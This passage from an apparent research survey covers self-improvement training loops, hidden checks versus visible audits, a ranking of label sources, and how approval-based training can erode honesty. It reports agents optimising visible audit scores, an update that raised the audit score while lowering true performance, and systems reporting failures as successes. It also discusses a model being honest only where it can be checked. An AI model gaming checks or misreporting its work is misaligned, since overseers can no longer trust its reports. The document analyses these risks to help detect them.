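The hidden check gave the best score for every model, with one tie. Showing the agent its audit scores usually made the result worse, which is consistent with the agent aiming for those scores. But the runs varied a lot, and the conditions did not all try the same number of updates. When Guo and colleagues equalized that number for four models, the average score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and 15.4 with the hidden check. Most of the gain seems to come from being able to keep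 the old version, and a smaller part from the outside evidence. In three other games, the hidden check did better than no gate in 9 of 12 comparisons and tied in 2.

The hidden check was only a sample. In one run, it accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score on the final games from 17.6 to 13.8.

### Ranking the sources of labels

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least reliable: formal verifiers, running code against tests, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. In the papers they surveyed, self-improvement loops with stronger evaluators showed more improvement, though they describe this as a pattern, not a measured law. The most reliable checks also cover the fewest tasks. The table extends their ranking to the outside labels in this field, from the narrowest and most reliable to the broadest.

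| Source of the label | What it can judge | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Formal statements and proofs | The formal statement may not match what people meant |
| Game rules or a physical measurement | Events with an observable result | Noise, a faulty instrument, unrepresentative conditions |
| Answer key | Questions with a short known answer | Wrong keys, unfamiliar notation, lucky guesses |
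| Program tests | Software behaviour | Cases that the tests leave out |
| Human approval, and models trained to predict it | Nearly anything a person can read | Errors that people can't see, and a liking for persuasive style |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide. An expert with a week can judge a program better than a poor test suite can, and a careful reader may be better than an answer key full of mistakes. The lower rows are also easier for a model to influence, because its phrasing can change a person's mind but can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

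A judge model that imitates human approval adds errors of its own. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that such judges agree with people about 80% of the time but favour longer answers, answers shown in certain positions and text like their own. They also cite a finding that true quality rises and then falls as a model optimises harder against a learned reward.

### Honesty and other qualities without a cheap check

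Many of the qualities people most want from a model, such as honesty, good judgement and sound research ideas, have no answer key, so developers often train on human approval instead. The labels accurately record what people approved, but training on them makes the model produce more of what earns approval, which may differ from the quality the developer wanted.

Suppose people rate answers to questions that they can't check themselves. The model admits that it doesn't know in 40% of its answers, is confident and right in 30%, and confident and wrong in 30%. The raters approve 30% of the admissions and 80% of the confident answers, whether right or wrong. Each round trains the model on exactly the approved answers.

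| | Admits not knowing | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| After one round | 20% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| After two rounds | 9% | 46% | 46% | 76% |

Approval and the share of confident errors both rise steadily. If the loop continues, admissions of uncertainty disappear because they score lower and the loop keeps selecting by score. This can happen even with careful raters, if they approve of confidence on questions where they can't tell right from wrong. The same raters may teach the model to be accurate on questions they can check, so a developer who tests only on those questions will miss the problem.

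Better labels for factual accuracy would help, but they wouldn't measure honesty. An honest model says what it believes, even if the belief is mistaken. An answer key would also reward a model that believes one thing and says another, as long as its answer is correct. To label honesty directly, someone would need to know what the model believes, and no outside measurement shows that.

Some parts of honesty can be checked, though. If an agent says that it ran its tests, a log outside its control can show whether it did. If the developer puts a fact in the prompt and the model later denies it, the denial is good evidence that the model was dishonest or failed to use the information. These checks matter most where the rewards favor dishonesty. Chen and colleagues cite systems that reported failures as successes when training rewarded them for completing tasks.

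For other qualities, developers can break a judgement into parts that someone can verify, such as whether a source supports each claim in a report. Research ideas are harder to divide this way. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which twelve leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already scored. The models showed a pervasive bias towards optimism. Yi and colleagues' theorem implies that training on such a model's approval would tend to pass on its optimism.

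A developer can also estimate how often human raters approve wrong answers by having them rate answers to questions that the developer can answer but they can't, as Rajput and colleagues did with their verifiers. If raters approve 50% of the wrong answers to these questions, their approval on similar questions without known answers deserves little trust. But the estimate applies to those other questions only if the raters and the model treat both sets alike. A model that can recognise which of its statements people can check could be honest in those and still say whatever wins approval elsewhere.
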